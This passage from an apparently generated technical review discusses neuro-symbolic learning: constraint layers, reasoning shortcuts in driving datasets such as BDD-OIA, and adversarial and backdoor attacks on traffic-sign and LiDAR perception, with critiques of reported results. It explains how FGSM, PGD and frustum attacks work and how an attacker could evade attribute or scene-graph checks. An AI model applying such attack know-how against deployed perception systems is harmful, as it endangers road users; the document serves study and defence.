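| C | 0.007 / 0.061 | 1.000 / 0.021 | 1.000 / 0.063 | 1.000 / 0.256 |
| D | 0.133 / 0.164 | 0.998 / 0.021 | 0.998 / 0.148 | 1.000 / 0.291 |

The semantic probabilistic layer has the best exact-match score on all four datasets. DeepProbLog is almost perfectly consistent but gets fewer answers right than the plain network.

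The plain network's measured consistency is probably too low. On datasets C and D, it is lower than the network's exact match, which should be impossible because an entirely correct answer satisfies the ontology from which the data came. It is also strange that semantic loss, even with λ = 0.0001, raised consistency on dataset A from 0.291 to 0.981 while barely changing exact match. The difference in consistency between the plain network and semantic loss is therefore less reliable than the differences in exact match.

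In a second experiment, the networks received the kinds of both individuals as known facts and had to predict only the relations. The plain network was now consistent on 69% to 89% of examples, and semantic loss made almost no difference. The semantic probabilistic layer was again always consistent. It raised exact match on three datasets, for example from 0.145 to 0.231 on A, but on D its exact match was slightly lower than the plain network's (0.462 against 0.469).

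The layer could use these facts without retraining, because conditioning handles known facts at inference in the same way as constraints. By the reasoning of the accuracy proof, adding true facts can't lower a network's exact match if its most probable answer is computed exactly. Yet the layer's exact match on dataset B was 0.500 without the facts and 0.336 with them. The two experiments presumably used different generated data or different trained networks, and the results may vary more than the spread over three runs suggests. Lazzari and colleagues used only synthetic data, and they too had no variant that applied the constraints to the plain network at inference.

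### The cost of exact conditioning

Semantic conditioning during training, like semantic loss, has to compute P(K) for every example at every step. When conditioning is used only at inference, it just has to find the most probable prediction that the rules allow, once for each new image.

Both problems are intractable in the worst case but become easy when the constraints link the labels in a nearly tree-like way. The time then grows linearly with the number of labels, but exponentially with a measure of how far the links depart from a tree. In the experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, conditioning added no significant time to running the network.

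Finding the most probable answer that satisfies a constraint is generally easier than adding up the probabilities of all the answers that do. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, examine which kinds of constraints allow which computation. One example is matching, where each item may belong to at most one pair. Software that tracks cars in video faces a similar constraint, because each car in one frame can be at most one car in the next. A fast algorithm finds the most probable set of pairs, but no compact circuit of the usual kind can represent the constraint. Engineers could therefore enforce it at inference but could not use the standard circuit method for training.

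Many published tests are too small to reveal such limits. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that the image tasks in the original semantic-loss study had only ten classes, while a real classification task can have thousands. Ontologies reach the limit while still small. The number of clauses in Lazzari and colleagues' formulas grew exponentially with the size of the ontology, and some ontologies with at most 25 kinds of things and 25 relations failed to compile within ten minutes.

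ROAD-R's constraints are manageable by comparison, because conditioning at inference would give its fast MaxSAT solver the same problem with different prices.

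## BDD-OIA: right driving actions from wrong concepts

In ROAD-R, people had annotated every label that the constraints mention, but constraints can also help when such annotations are missing. If a rule connects what is in the picture with what the car should do, a network can learn to recognise what is in the picture from labels for the driving action alone. This saves a lot of annotation, but the network may learn the wrong concepts. It can choose the right action on every image and never break a rule while mistaking pedestrians for red lights. Training through the constraints makes this kind of error, called a reasoning shortcut, possible.

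### The task

BDD-OIA is a dataset of single frames from dashboard cameras, with 16,082 for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. A system has to decide which of four actions are safe: driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. On the way to this decision it predicts 21 concepts, which are yes-or-no features of the scene such as "green light" or "stop sign". Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, give examples of the rules that link concepts and actions, where → means "implies":

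- green light ∨ following traffic ∨ clear road → forward
- red light ∨ stop sign ∨ obstacle → stop
- stop → ¬forward

The dataset has annotations for both actions and concepts. In the usual experiment, though, the network trains only on the actions, because concept annotations are expensive and most projects don't have them. Researchers then use the concept annotations to check what the network has learned.

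### How a network learns concepts from actions

A probabilistic neuro-symbolic predictor such as DeepProbLog has two parts: a neural network that scores the concepts, and a logic program that works out the action from them. One training step goes like this:

1. The network gives each concept a score, which the program treats as a probability.
2. The program applies the rules to every combination of concepts to find the action that follows from it.
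3. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that lead to the annotated action.
4. The loss is minus the logarithm of this sum. Its gradient passes back through the sum to the concept scores, and from there to the network's weights.

In practice, DeepProbLog and semantic loss both compile the rules into a circuit instead of listing the combinations. Semantic loss has the same weakness as DeepProbLog when only the actions have labels.

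The simplest version of the task has two concepts and one rule: the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian but no traffic light, and its annotation is "stop". Early in training, the network scores "pedestrian" at 0.2 and "red light" at 0.4. The probability of stopping is 1 minus the probability that both are absent:

P(stop) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52

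The loss is −ln 0.52 = 0.65. Its slope is −1.15 for the pedestrian score and −1.54 for the red-light score, so training raises both, but it raises the wrong one faster. Suppose later in training the scores on this image are 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light". P(stop) is now 0.93, and the slopes are −0.11 and −0.75. An early lead tends to grow, because once one concept's score is high enough to account for the stop, raising the other score barely reduces the loss.

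Images annotated "go" push both scores down. The two kinds of image teach the network to distinguish scenes with a reason to stop from scenes without one, but the annotations don't differentiate between the reasons.

The full rules can even push a concept's score in the wrong direction. When a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that has a green light, the first two rules above, applied literally, require the car to drive forward and to stop. The third rule forbids doing both, so no admissible prediction contains both a green light and an obstacle. If the annotation is "stop", training has to lower the green-light score even though the light is green.

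### Twenty-seven ways to be right

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues count shortcuts by considering the ways a network could systematically map true concepts to predicted ones. With two concepts, pedestrian and red light, there are four true situations: neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. A deterministic mapping assigns one predicted situation to each true situation, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings.

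Most of these lead to wrong actions. "Neither" is the only situation in which the car may go, so the network has to predict it correctly. For each of the other three, any of the three stopping situations gives the right action. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that always give the right action. One of them is the intended one, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Two of those are shown here next to the intended mapping:

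| True situation | Intended | Concepts swapped | Every reason is a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light |

All 27 satisfy the rule and have the same training loss and the same accuracy on the actions. Marconato and colleagues show that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data of the same kind, as long as several combinations of concepts lead to the same label.

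The number of shortcuts grows very quickly. If M combinations lead to the same action, they contribute a factor of M^M to the count. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and the count is 7⁷ = 823,543.

Gaps in the training data allow more wrong mappings to fit. If the two-concept data contains no image with both a pedestrian and a red light, 36 mappings fit it. Nine of these map the missing situation to an empty road, so the car would drive on.

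A large count shows that the action labels alone don't determine which mapping a network learns. It doesn't mean that the network will probably learn a shortcut, because training doesn't choose among the mappings at random. Pedestrians look very different from traffic lights, which may make the intended mapping easier to learn than a scrambled one. The count also covers only deterministic mappings, but this is less of a limitation for probabilistic predictors than it seems. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the data, if there are no deterministic shortcuts then there are no others.

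The design of the network can also reduce the count. If the pedestrian score could depend only on pedestrians, and the red-light score only on red lights, only the intended mapping would remain of the 27. With handwritten digits, engineers can get close to this by giving the network one digit at a time. A dashcam frame shows everything at once, so the part of the network that computes "red light" can use the pixels of a pedestrian.

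Bortolotti and colleagues wrote a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. It works for every task in their collection except BDD-OIA, which doesn't meet the program's assumptions.

### When the rules change

If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the car still takes the correct action and stops. The confusion becomes dangerous when someone uses the same concepts with different rules. The standard example is an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. An engineer can write this exception in one line without changing the network's weights, but the network would still confuse pedestrians with red lights, and the vehicle could fail to stop for them.

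In the example above, the network scored the pedestrian at 0.3 and the non-existent red light at 0.9. Under the emergency rule, only the pedestrian score counts, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.93 to 0.3 and the vehicle drives towards the person.

Of the 27 mappings, 15 make the vehicle drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight never do that but make it stop unnecessarily at some red lights. The other four, including the intended one, always give the right action under both sets of rules.

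One of the main reasons to keep the rules separate from the network is to be able to change them without retraining. That was fairly safe in the traffic-light examples, because the network had learned each colour from annotations of that colour. Here, the network learned what the concepts mean only through the old rules, so the meanings it learned may work only with those rules.

Shortcuts also cause trouble when the rules stay the same. If the car displays its reason for stopping, the driver may see a red light reported that isn't there. Shortcuts also weaken formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is present is of little use if pedestrians activate "red light" instead.

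### Measurements on artificial traffic scenes

BDD-OIA is a fixed set of photographs, so researchers can't use it to test such rule changes systematically. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore created SDD-OIA, in which a program renders three-dimensional traffic scenes. The program picks the actions, then concepts that lead to them, and then draws a scene with those concepts. By default, SDD-OIA uses the same concepts and rules as BDD-OIA. It belongs to rsbench, a collection of tasks and measures for studying reasoning shortcuts.

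They trained five systems on it, with ten runs each:

- DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both apply the given rules, one with probabilities and the other with fuzzy logic. They trained on action labels only.
- A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and then learns its own simple formula for the actions. It also had concept labels for about 700 images, covering nine of the concepts.
- A plain neural network and a network based on CLIP, a pretrained image model, go straight from the image to the actions. Bortolotti and colleagues extracted concepts from these two networks afterwards, with a method that adds some noise.

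The table gives average F1 scores. In the last column, the emergency rules apply:

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP-based network | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog computes its actions from the concepts, so random mistakes in the concepts should make the actions worse too. But its actions are much better than its concepts, which score 0.49. This suggests that many of the mistakes still lead to the right action under the rules, and that the concept score doesn't simply reflect how hard the concepts are to recognise. Bortolotti and colleagues also measured how far a system merges different true situations into the same predicted concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepProbLog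 scored 0.86.

The effect is clearer on a simpler rsbench task, in which a system learns digits from the sums of pairs. Each training pair contains either two even digits or two odd ones, so the system can misidentify digits in many ways and still get every training sum right. DeepProbLog reached an F1 of 0.94 for the sums and 0.06 for the digits.

The emergency column is harder to interpret. DeepProbLog lost 0.18, as one would expect from confused concepts, but the plain network lost far more and the CLIP-based network only 0.09. Those two have no separate set of rules that an engineer could replace. If the CLIP-based network got no other information about the new rules, its 0.81 means a system can do well on this test without applying them. The drop is therefore only a rough measure of the harm from shortcuts, but it does show that explicit rules didn't make DeepProbLog the most robust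 of the five.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to label some of the concepts. The two-concept example shows why the choice of concept matters. The table gives the number of mappings that remain if the network fits the additional information perfectly in all four situations:

| Additional training information | Mappings left | Of these, dangerous in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 15 |
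| Pedestrian labels | 4 | 0 |
| Red-light labels | 4 | 2 |
| Correct actions in emergencies | 4 | 0 |
| Labels for both concepts | 1 | 0 |

Pedestrian labels remove the danger completely, although the network may still be wrong about a red light when a pedestrian is also present. With red-light labels, it can still miss a pedestrian standing at a red light, because the light alone is enough to require a stop.

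A few concept labels help less when there are 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires annotated examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the annotated combinations and still be wrong about the others. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, and BDD-OIA has only 16,082 training images. The practical requirement is smaller by an unknown amount, because many combinations never occur on a real road.

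BDD-OIA's concept labels are themselves flawed. The dataset was built to explain driving decisions, so its labels record the reasons for an action. A red light is reason enough to stop, so a pedestrian in the same frame may go unlabelled. Training on such labels penalises a network for detecting that pedestrian, and testing on them counts the detection as a mistake. The label in effect means "a pedestrian is the reason for stopping" rather than "a pedestrian is present", which is the confusion that concept labels are supposed to prevent. An emergency vehicle may drive through the red light, so these pedestrians are the ones it most needs to detect.

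Training on emergency actions as well as ordinary ones is multi-task learning. In the table, it works as well as labelling pedestrians, because the correct action in an emergency reveals whether a pedestrian is there. Other second tasks help less. Marconato and colleagues discuss a network that learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it must also decide whether the first digit is larger, it can still misread the pairs as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1. They recommend adding the product instead and claim that this leaves only the correct reading, but exchanging 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Combining all three tasks would exclude these exchanges. In their survey of results, multi-task learning worked on digit tasks, but they list no test of it on driving.

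Engineers can also add constraints, such as a rule that red and green lights never appear together. This helps if the data contains pedestrians at green lights, because a network that classified such a pedestrian as a red light would violate the rule. But it works only if the other rules allow a pedestrian at a green light, and the three rules quoted earlier do not.

**Ensembles that show uncertainty.** In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) accept that shortcuts will occur and try to make them visible. An ordinary predictor tends to settle on one mapping with very high confidence. BEARS trains several networks to predict the right actions but disagree about the concepts, then averages their predictions.

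Suppose one network classifies every reason to stop as a red light, and another classifies every reason as a pedestrian. For an image of a pedestrian, averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Both networks make the same predictions for green lights, so confidence in that concept stays high. The uncertainty therefore identifies the concepts that the training data doesn't determine, without needing any concept labels.

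The program has to average the networks' probabilities for each whole combination of concepts. Each network gives a probability of 1 that there is a reason to stop, so the averaged combinations also give a stopping probability of 1. If the program averaged each concept separately and treated the two averages as independent, it would get 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 1.

In experiments on four datasets, including BDD-OIA, BEARS gave three neuro-symbolic systems better-calibrated confidence in their concepts than existing methods did. It also helped choose which concepts people should annotate. But it doesn't correct the concepts. If an emergency vehicle's system assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian being present, someone still has to decide that the vehicle must slow down. The networks that BEARS averages can also all make the same mistake, and the average then assigns high confidence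 to a wrong answer.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use a handful of labelled images to build a prototype of each concept. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the concept's probability depends on how close a new image is to that prototype. If the squared distance is 1 to the "pedestrian" prototype and 3 to the "no pedestrian" prototype, the probability of a pedestrian is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88.

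Training still uses the rules, but each correction now also depends on these distances. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of an image close to the prototype for "dog" and far from the prototype for "shark". The correction is about 2.0 for "dog" and 0.0005 for "shark", while an ordinary network with semantic loss would get corrections of about the same size for every animal.

With a single labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on the task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report a significant improvement on BDD-OIA.

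Prototypes provably reduce the number of shortcuts, but the proof assumes that the images of each concept form a separate cluster. This is plausible for digits, but a pedestrian may take up a small part of a dashcam frame, and two frames with pedestrians can differ in almost everything else.

The 2026 overview supports this caution. It lists four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA: concept labels, prototypes, and two methods that need no concept labels. None prevented all the shortcuts, although concept labels and prototypes both did on the digit and shape tasks. A remedy that leaves some shortcuts may still have improved the concepts a lot, but success on the simpler tasks evidently doesn't reliably predict success on driving scenes.

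### A vision-language model on SDD-OIA

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in words. Such models have already learned what a pedestrian is from huge numbers of captioned pictures. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) tested whether they still need rules or concept labels, using Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on several rsbench tasks.

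Their version of SDD-OIA has 6,820 training images, 1,464 test images and 1,000 images with combinations of actions that are missing from the training data. The same rules apply to all three sets, so this test differs from the emergency scenario. An answer counts as correct only if all four actions are right.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of using the model. When trained to answer directly with the actions, it did much worse on the new combinations than on the ordinary test images, which suggests that it hadn't learned the rules. Another method, Prism, has the vision-language model describe the scene and a language model reason about the description. It got 15.64% of the ordinary test images right and 17.08% of the new combinations.

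Their own method, VLC, has the model list the concepts and then applies the exact rules with a circuit. Without further training, the model never got all the concepts in an image right. After training on concept labels, it got them all right on 37.33% of the test images and 31.92% of the new combinations, and VLC had the highest action accuracy on both sets. Since correct concepts and exact rules always give correct actions, the actions must have been right at least as often as the complete lists of concepts.

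The 37% figure is a strict measure because it requires all 21 concepts to be right at once. If the mistakes were independent, about 95% accuracy on each concept would produce it. But 95% accuracy on "pedestrian" would still be far too low for a self-driving car.

The simpler tasks show more clearly what the exact rules add. In one, the model is given a row of handwritten zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. When trained directly on the answers for rows of three digits, it was right on 99.8% of such rows but only 46.6% of rows of five, no better than guessing. VLC, trained to read the digits in rows of three, reached 99.8% and 90.5%. Direct training did generalise well with a different model of similar size on a task about shapes and colours. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

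### Labelling the concepts first

VLC uses a simple alternative to DeepProbLog's approach. It trains the network on concept labels and applies the rules only afterwards. This avoids the mechanism that produces reasoning shortcuts, because the loss compares the network's "pedestrian" predictions with annotations of pedestrians. Mistaking a pedestrian for a red light therefore increases the loss, even though the action would be the same. An engineer can then change the rules without relying on concept meanings that the old rules happened to allow.

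The network will still make ordinary recognition errors, and exact rules pass them on to the actions. Chen and colleagues measured this by randomly flipping correct concept labels before applying the rules. With no flips, every action was right, and accuracy fell steadily as they flipped more labels. These errors are easy to measure with concept labels, but action accuracy doesn't reveal a shortcut.

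Labelling all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA's training images takes about 338,000 yes-or-no decisions, compared with about 64,000 for the four actions. The labels must also record every concept present in the scene, not just the reason for the action. DeepProbLog can train on such labels too where they exist, so the choice isn't strictly between using the rules during training and applying them afterwards. Exact rules and concept labels each helped in Chen and colleagues' test with rows of five digits. Without further training, the model was right 49.5% of the time when it answered directly, although its instructions stated the rule. Applying the exact rule to the digits it read raised this to 72.8%, and training it to read the digits raised it to the 90.5% mentioned above.

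## NeuroShield: traffic signs under adversarial attack

So far, the networks have made mistakes on ordinary images, but an attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, and often invisibly, so that the network gets it wrong. Rules about shape and colour seem like a natural defence. A stop sign is a red octagon and a speed-limit sign is round, so a few faint specks shouldn't turn one into the other.

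### How small changes add up

An attacker who has the network's weights can use the gradient to change each pixel so that the loss increases. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does this in one step, moving every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time, while keeping the total change to each value within ε. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM.

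A common limit on the change to each pixel value is ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 in a score, the attack can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.02.

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the training images as the network learns and teach it to classify the attacked versions correctly.

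### Sign rules in the loss

*NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) adds rules to this defence. It uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. A table lists each kind's attributes, such as shape, colours and icon. The earlier RLDL also puts shape and colour rules in the loss. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), reports that RLDL beat ordinary networks under attack on the same signs.

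NeuroShield uses a modified ResNet-18 to turn an image into 512 numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict the kind of sign, and several small networks, called attribute heads, use them to predict the sign's attributes. Two extra terms in the loss connect the signs with their attributes.

The first term spreads the network's confidence over all signs with the same attributes. It is called "semantic loss", like Xu and colleagues' method, but works differently. Suppose eight speed-limit signs count as equivalent and the term has the same weight as the task loss. The combined loss is then lowest when the correct sign has a probability of 0.56 and each of the other seven has 0.06. Sarvestani and colleagues argue that this makes mistakes easier to interpret, but confusing a limit of 30 with one of 120 is a serious error for a driver.

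The second term penalises a confident sign prediction when the attributes don't support it:

penalty = −ln (product of the attribute scores / score of the sign)

If the product is larger than the sign's score, the penalty is zero. Suppose the network scores "stop sign" at 0.9, "octagon" at 0.8, "red" at 0.9 and the "STOP" icon at 0.7. The product of the three attribute scores is 0.504, its ratio to the sign's score is 0.56, and the penalty is 0.58. The full method also gives each attribute a weight, which rises if the network often gets that attribute wrong. An earlier version checked each attribute separately and had little effect on robustness.

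The penalty is the sum of −ln(score) over the attributes, plus ln(score of the sign). The first part is the ordinary loss for training a network on attribute labels. The second part discourages confidence in the sign until the attribute scores catch up. For an image that the network classifies correctly, the rules therefore act much like extra labels. No one has to annotate these by hand, because the table gives the attributes of every sign. Sarvestani and colleagues don't compare NeuroShield with a network that gets the same adversarial training and ordinary attribute labels, a comparison needed to find out whether the logic adds anything.

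### The results and a broken baseline

They trained each network for ten passes through the data and attacked it with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 98.67% | 36.7% | 25.5% |
| FGSM images only | 96.5% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| FGSM and clean images | 96.4% | 46.7% | 34.1% |
| PGD images only | 4.5% | 43.6% | 38.65% |
| PGD and clean images | 7.0% | 44.3% | 39.7% |
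| Rules, no attacked images | 97.9% | 38.3% | 19.9% |
| Rules, FGSM and clean images | 98.2% | 63.1% | 42.68% |
| Rules, PGD and clean images | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

The rules alone don't protect the network. Under PGD attack, it scored 19.9% with them and 25.5% without them. Sarvestani and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are not enough by themselves, and credit the combination of rules and adversarial training.

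Sarvestani and colleagues' headline result is a rise in accuracy under PGD from 38.65% to 56%, but the baseline can't be right. A network that recognises only 4.5% of clean signs can't recognise 38.65% of attacked ones if the attack is any good, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. They suggest that strong attacks distorted what the network learned about clean images. Yet adding clean images to training raised clean accuracy only to 7%, and it is hard to see how a penalty about shapes and colours would then raise it to 98.5%. A fault in the training or testing of these two baselines seems more likely.

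The rows for FGSM training are more credible. Adding the rules to adversarial training on clean and FGSM images raised accuracy from 46.7% to 63.1% under FGSM and from 34.1% to 42.68% under PGD. The gain of 8.6 points under PGD is the better estimate of the benefit, because a network can learn to resist the single step of FGSM without becoming hard to fool. Another version of NeuroShield, trained with FGSM at ε = 0.5, scored 74% under FGSM and only 25% under PGD. Sarvestani and colleagues report no repeated runs and don't say how many steps their PGD attack took, and a PGD attack with few steps can be weak.

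The NeuroShield paper also claims to outperform the best transformer-based defences, although its table shows one of them, LNL-MoEx-S, scoring higher under both attacks (77.8% and 59.4%). Those figures come from an earlier study that allowed much larger changes to the images, so the comparison doesn't show which defence is better.

### Attacking the attributes

NeuroShield uses its rules only in training. At test time, the classifier works directly from the 512 numbers, so removing the attribute heads would not change any sign prediction. Sarvestani and colleagues describe how a symbolic module could flag a "stop sign" that is neither red nor octagonal, but they don't test this.

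An attacker could also try to fool the check. The classifier and the attribute heads share most of the network, and gradients pass through all of it, so PGD could push an image towards "speed limit", "round" and "red border" at the same time. The predictions would then be wrong but satisfy every rule. Sarvestani and colleagues report no attack on the attributes.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found a similar limit for backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data. The network still learned the trigger, but a symbolic layer could block the attacker's chosen answer if it contradicted the logic. The attack could still succeed if the chosen answer satisfied the logic.

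In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach simple concept detectors to a trained network, then search for a small change to an image that breaks a rule such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". The network may still classify the altered image as a stop sign even though it no longer detects the octagon. An ordinary attack, which only tries to change the final answer, would miss this failure. They report that retraining on such images gives about as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training and removes more of the network's misleading associations.

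Rules can also help at test time. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021) combines a sign classifier with several weaker networks through rules about the shapes and contents of signs. It reports that this combination is more robust to several kinds of attack, including attacks on the physical sign, than adversarial training is.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a system that must rely on the attributes it predicts, because it computes the sign from them. Suppose an attacker makes the network classify a red no-entry sign as blue. No sign in the data has that combination of colour, shape and symbol. Chen and Zhao's method, RNPC, counts the combination towards the sign that differs from it in the fewest attributes. If every pair of signs differs in at least three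 attributes, the true sign is still the closest after one error.

The RNPC experiments use a subset of GTSRB that meets this condition. The full set presumably doesn't, because a 30 sign and a 50 sign differ only in the number. In a task that involved sums of five digits, where the data allowed for two errors, RNPC kept more than 80% accuracy under a strong PGD attack on one digit, while the same system without this correction fell below 40%.

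On the traffic signs, RNPC did no better than the uncorrected system. Attacking one attribute also made predictions of the others less accurate, so there was often more than one error to correct. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network uses one attribute as a clue to another. In their data, for example, every diamond is white, so the network may recognise white by the diamond shape. Adversarial training against attacks on randomly chosen attributes reduced this effect and made both systems more robust.

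### Seven comparisons with purely neural networks

The logic program also runs at test time in the systems that Richards and colleagues built with Scallop. For each task, the table compares the most accurate neuro-symbolic version with a purely neural network. The accuracy under attack is calculated from the share of correct answers that Richards and colleagues report were lost to the attack.

| Task | Accuracy, neural → neuro-symbolic | Accuracy under attack | Calibration error |
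|---|---|---|---|
| Add three handwritten digits | 97.5% → 97.8% | 79.9% → 91.2% | 0.019 → 0.018 |
| Add five digits | 28.3% → 96.8% | 0.3% → 85.9% | 0.345 → 0.028 |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% → 98.5% | 66.9% → 91.5% | 0.021 → 0.014 |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% → 71.5% | 2.2% → 1.9% | 0.127 → 0.161 |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% → 85.0% | 34.5% → 18.2% | 0.066 → 0.073 |
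| Follow a line between dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% → 73.4% | 20.8% → 0.7% | 0.036 → 0.038 |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% → 87.7% | 29.0% → 13.2% | 0.047 → 0.054 |

Calibration error measures how far a system's confidence is from its accuracy. A system that is 90% confident in a group of answers but right on 80% of them has an error of 0.1 for that group, and the table gives the average over all groups. Richards and colleagues also report the error for the worst group, which was usually higher for the neuro-symbolic systems even when they were more accurate. On the counting task, it was 0.684 against 0.321.

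The neuro-symbolic system was clearly more robust on the three digit tasks and less robust on the other four, although the attack defeated both systems almost completely on the photographs. In the digit tasks, the program does exact arithmetic that the neural network has to learn from examples, and an attack can target what a network learns. The leaf program looks up the species from the predicted shape, margin and texture, so one wrong attribute can change the species. This may be why the exact program didn't help.

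Richards and colleagues count a system as more interpretable if people can inspect its intermediate steps, so the neuro-symbolic systems are more interpretable by definition. Inspecting those steps proved useful on Pathfinder, where the network was supposed to give the program the positions of dots and the lines connecting them. When the researchers plotted the network's output, they found the same pattern in the same part of every image, with one dot switched on or off to signal the answer. The system that relied on this reasoning shortcut lost nearly all its accuracy under attack.

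### Looking for implausible scenes

Some attacks leave an object's appearance unchanged. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, consider a car with a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car's software checks that the two sensors agree by projecting each three-dimensional LiDAR box onto the camera image. In a frustum attack, the attacker moves a box along the camera's line of sight and adjusts its size, within plausible limits, so that it still covers the same part of the image. A vehicle can appear more than 40 metres from its true position while its projection overlaps the camera's box with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

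Hallyburton and Pajic propose a perception system that detects objects and their relations together and outputs both as a scene graph. Each object is a node, and each relation, such as "the van is in front of the truck", is a link between two nodes. Software would check each sensor's graph against common-sense and physical constraints, then compare the graphs with each other. It would flag contradictions and give the suspicious data less weight.

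Their demonstration is much simpler. The main example is a single scene from the driving simulator CARLA, with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck. They used a general-purpose vision-language model to build a scene graph from the camera image. They built the LiDAR graph by finding boxes with an ordinary detector and working out the relations with hand-written geometric rules. When the simulated attack moved the van away from the car, the LiDAR graph contradicted the camera graph about the van and the truck, even though the boxes alone had shown nothing wrong.

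The example shows that relations can reveal an attack that box overlap misses, but not how often the method would catch such attacks, or how often it would raise a false alarm because the vision-language model had misjudged a distance. An attacker who knew about the check could also evade it by moving the van only as far as the relations allow, though this would limit the attack.

Hallyburton and Pajic write that they "advocate for a paradigm shift", which describes the paper well. They show an existing model detecting objects and relations jointly in an image, but they don't use it to catch the attack. They leave for future work specialised driving models, graphs that change over time and a way to handle noisy graphs. They say the vision-language model is too slow and demanding to use in a car.

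### What a failed attack establishes

NeuroShield's 56% accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst possible changes of that size, because PGD can miss changes that would fool the network. An attack with more steps, several random starting points or a design tailored to this network could find them and lower the figure.

The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of attack. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested sign classifiers against shadows, patches of light and printed stickers. Compressing the images as JPEGs raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by 8.7 points against stickers but lowered it by 11.8 points against shadows. Each of the nine existing defences they tried made the network worse in at least one test. Their own method, LAMDA, which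 trains the network with written descriptions of the signs, improved accuracy in every test, by up to 13.2 points. But they designed the attacks to fool two other networks and never adapted them to LAMDA. They also left adversarial training out of the comparison.

Attacks are still a fair way to compare two defences if the baseline works and the attacker adapts to each defence. Only a mathematical proof can show that no change within a given limit fools a network, and even a proof for ε = 8/255 wouldn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by far more.

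## Proving a safety property: training for it or repairing the network

A formal verifier is a program that checks a whole set of inputs at once, whereas an attack such as PGD tries altered inputs one at a time. The verifier may prove that the network has the required property on every input in the set, find an input on which the property fails (a counterexample), or run out of time.

### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

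Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has one input, x, and two neurons, A and B, which replace negative values with 0:

- A = max(0, 2x + 8)
- B = max(0, −3x − 7)
- output = 2 − A + 5B

Suppose the output must never be above 0 when x is between −2 and 0. Testing can't prove this because there are infinitely many such inputs, but a verifier can compute the range of each neuron's values. A lies between 4 and 8, and B is always 0 because −3x − 7 is at most −1. The output therefore lies between −6 and −2, which proves the property.

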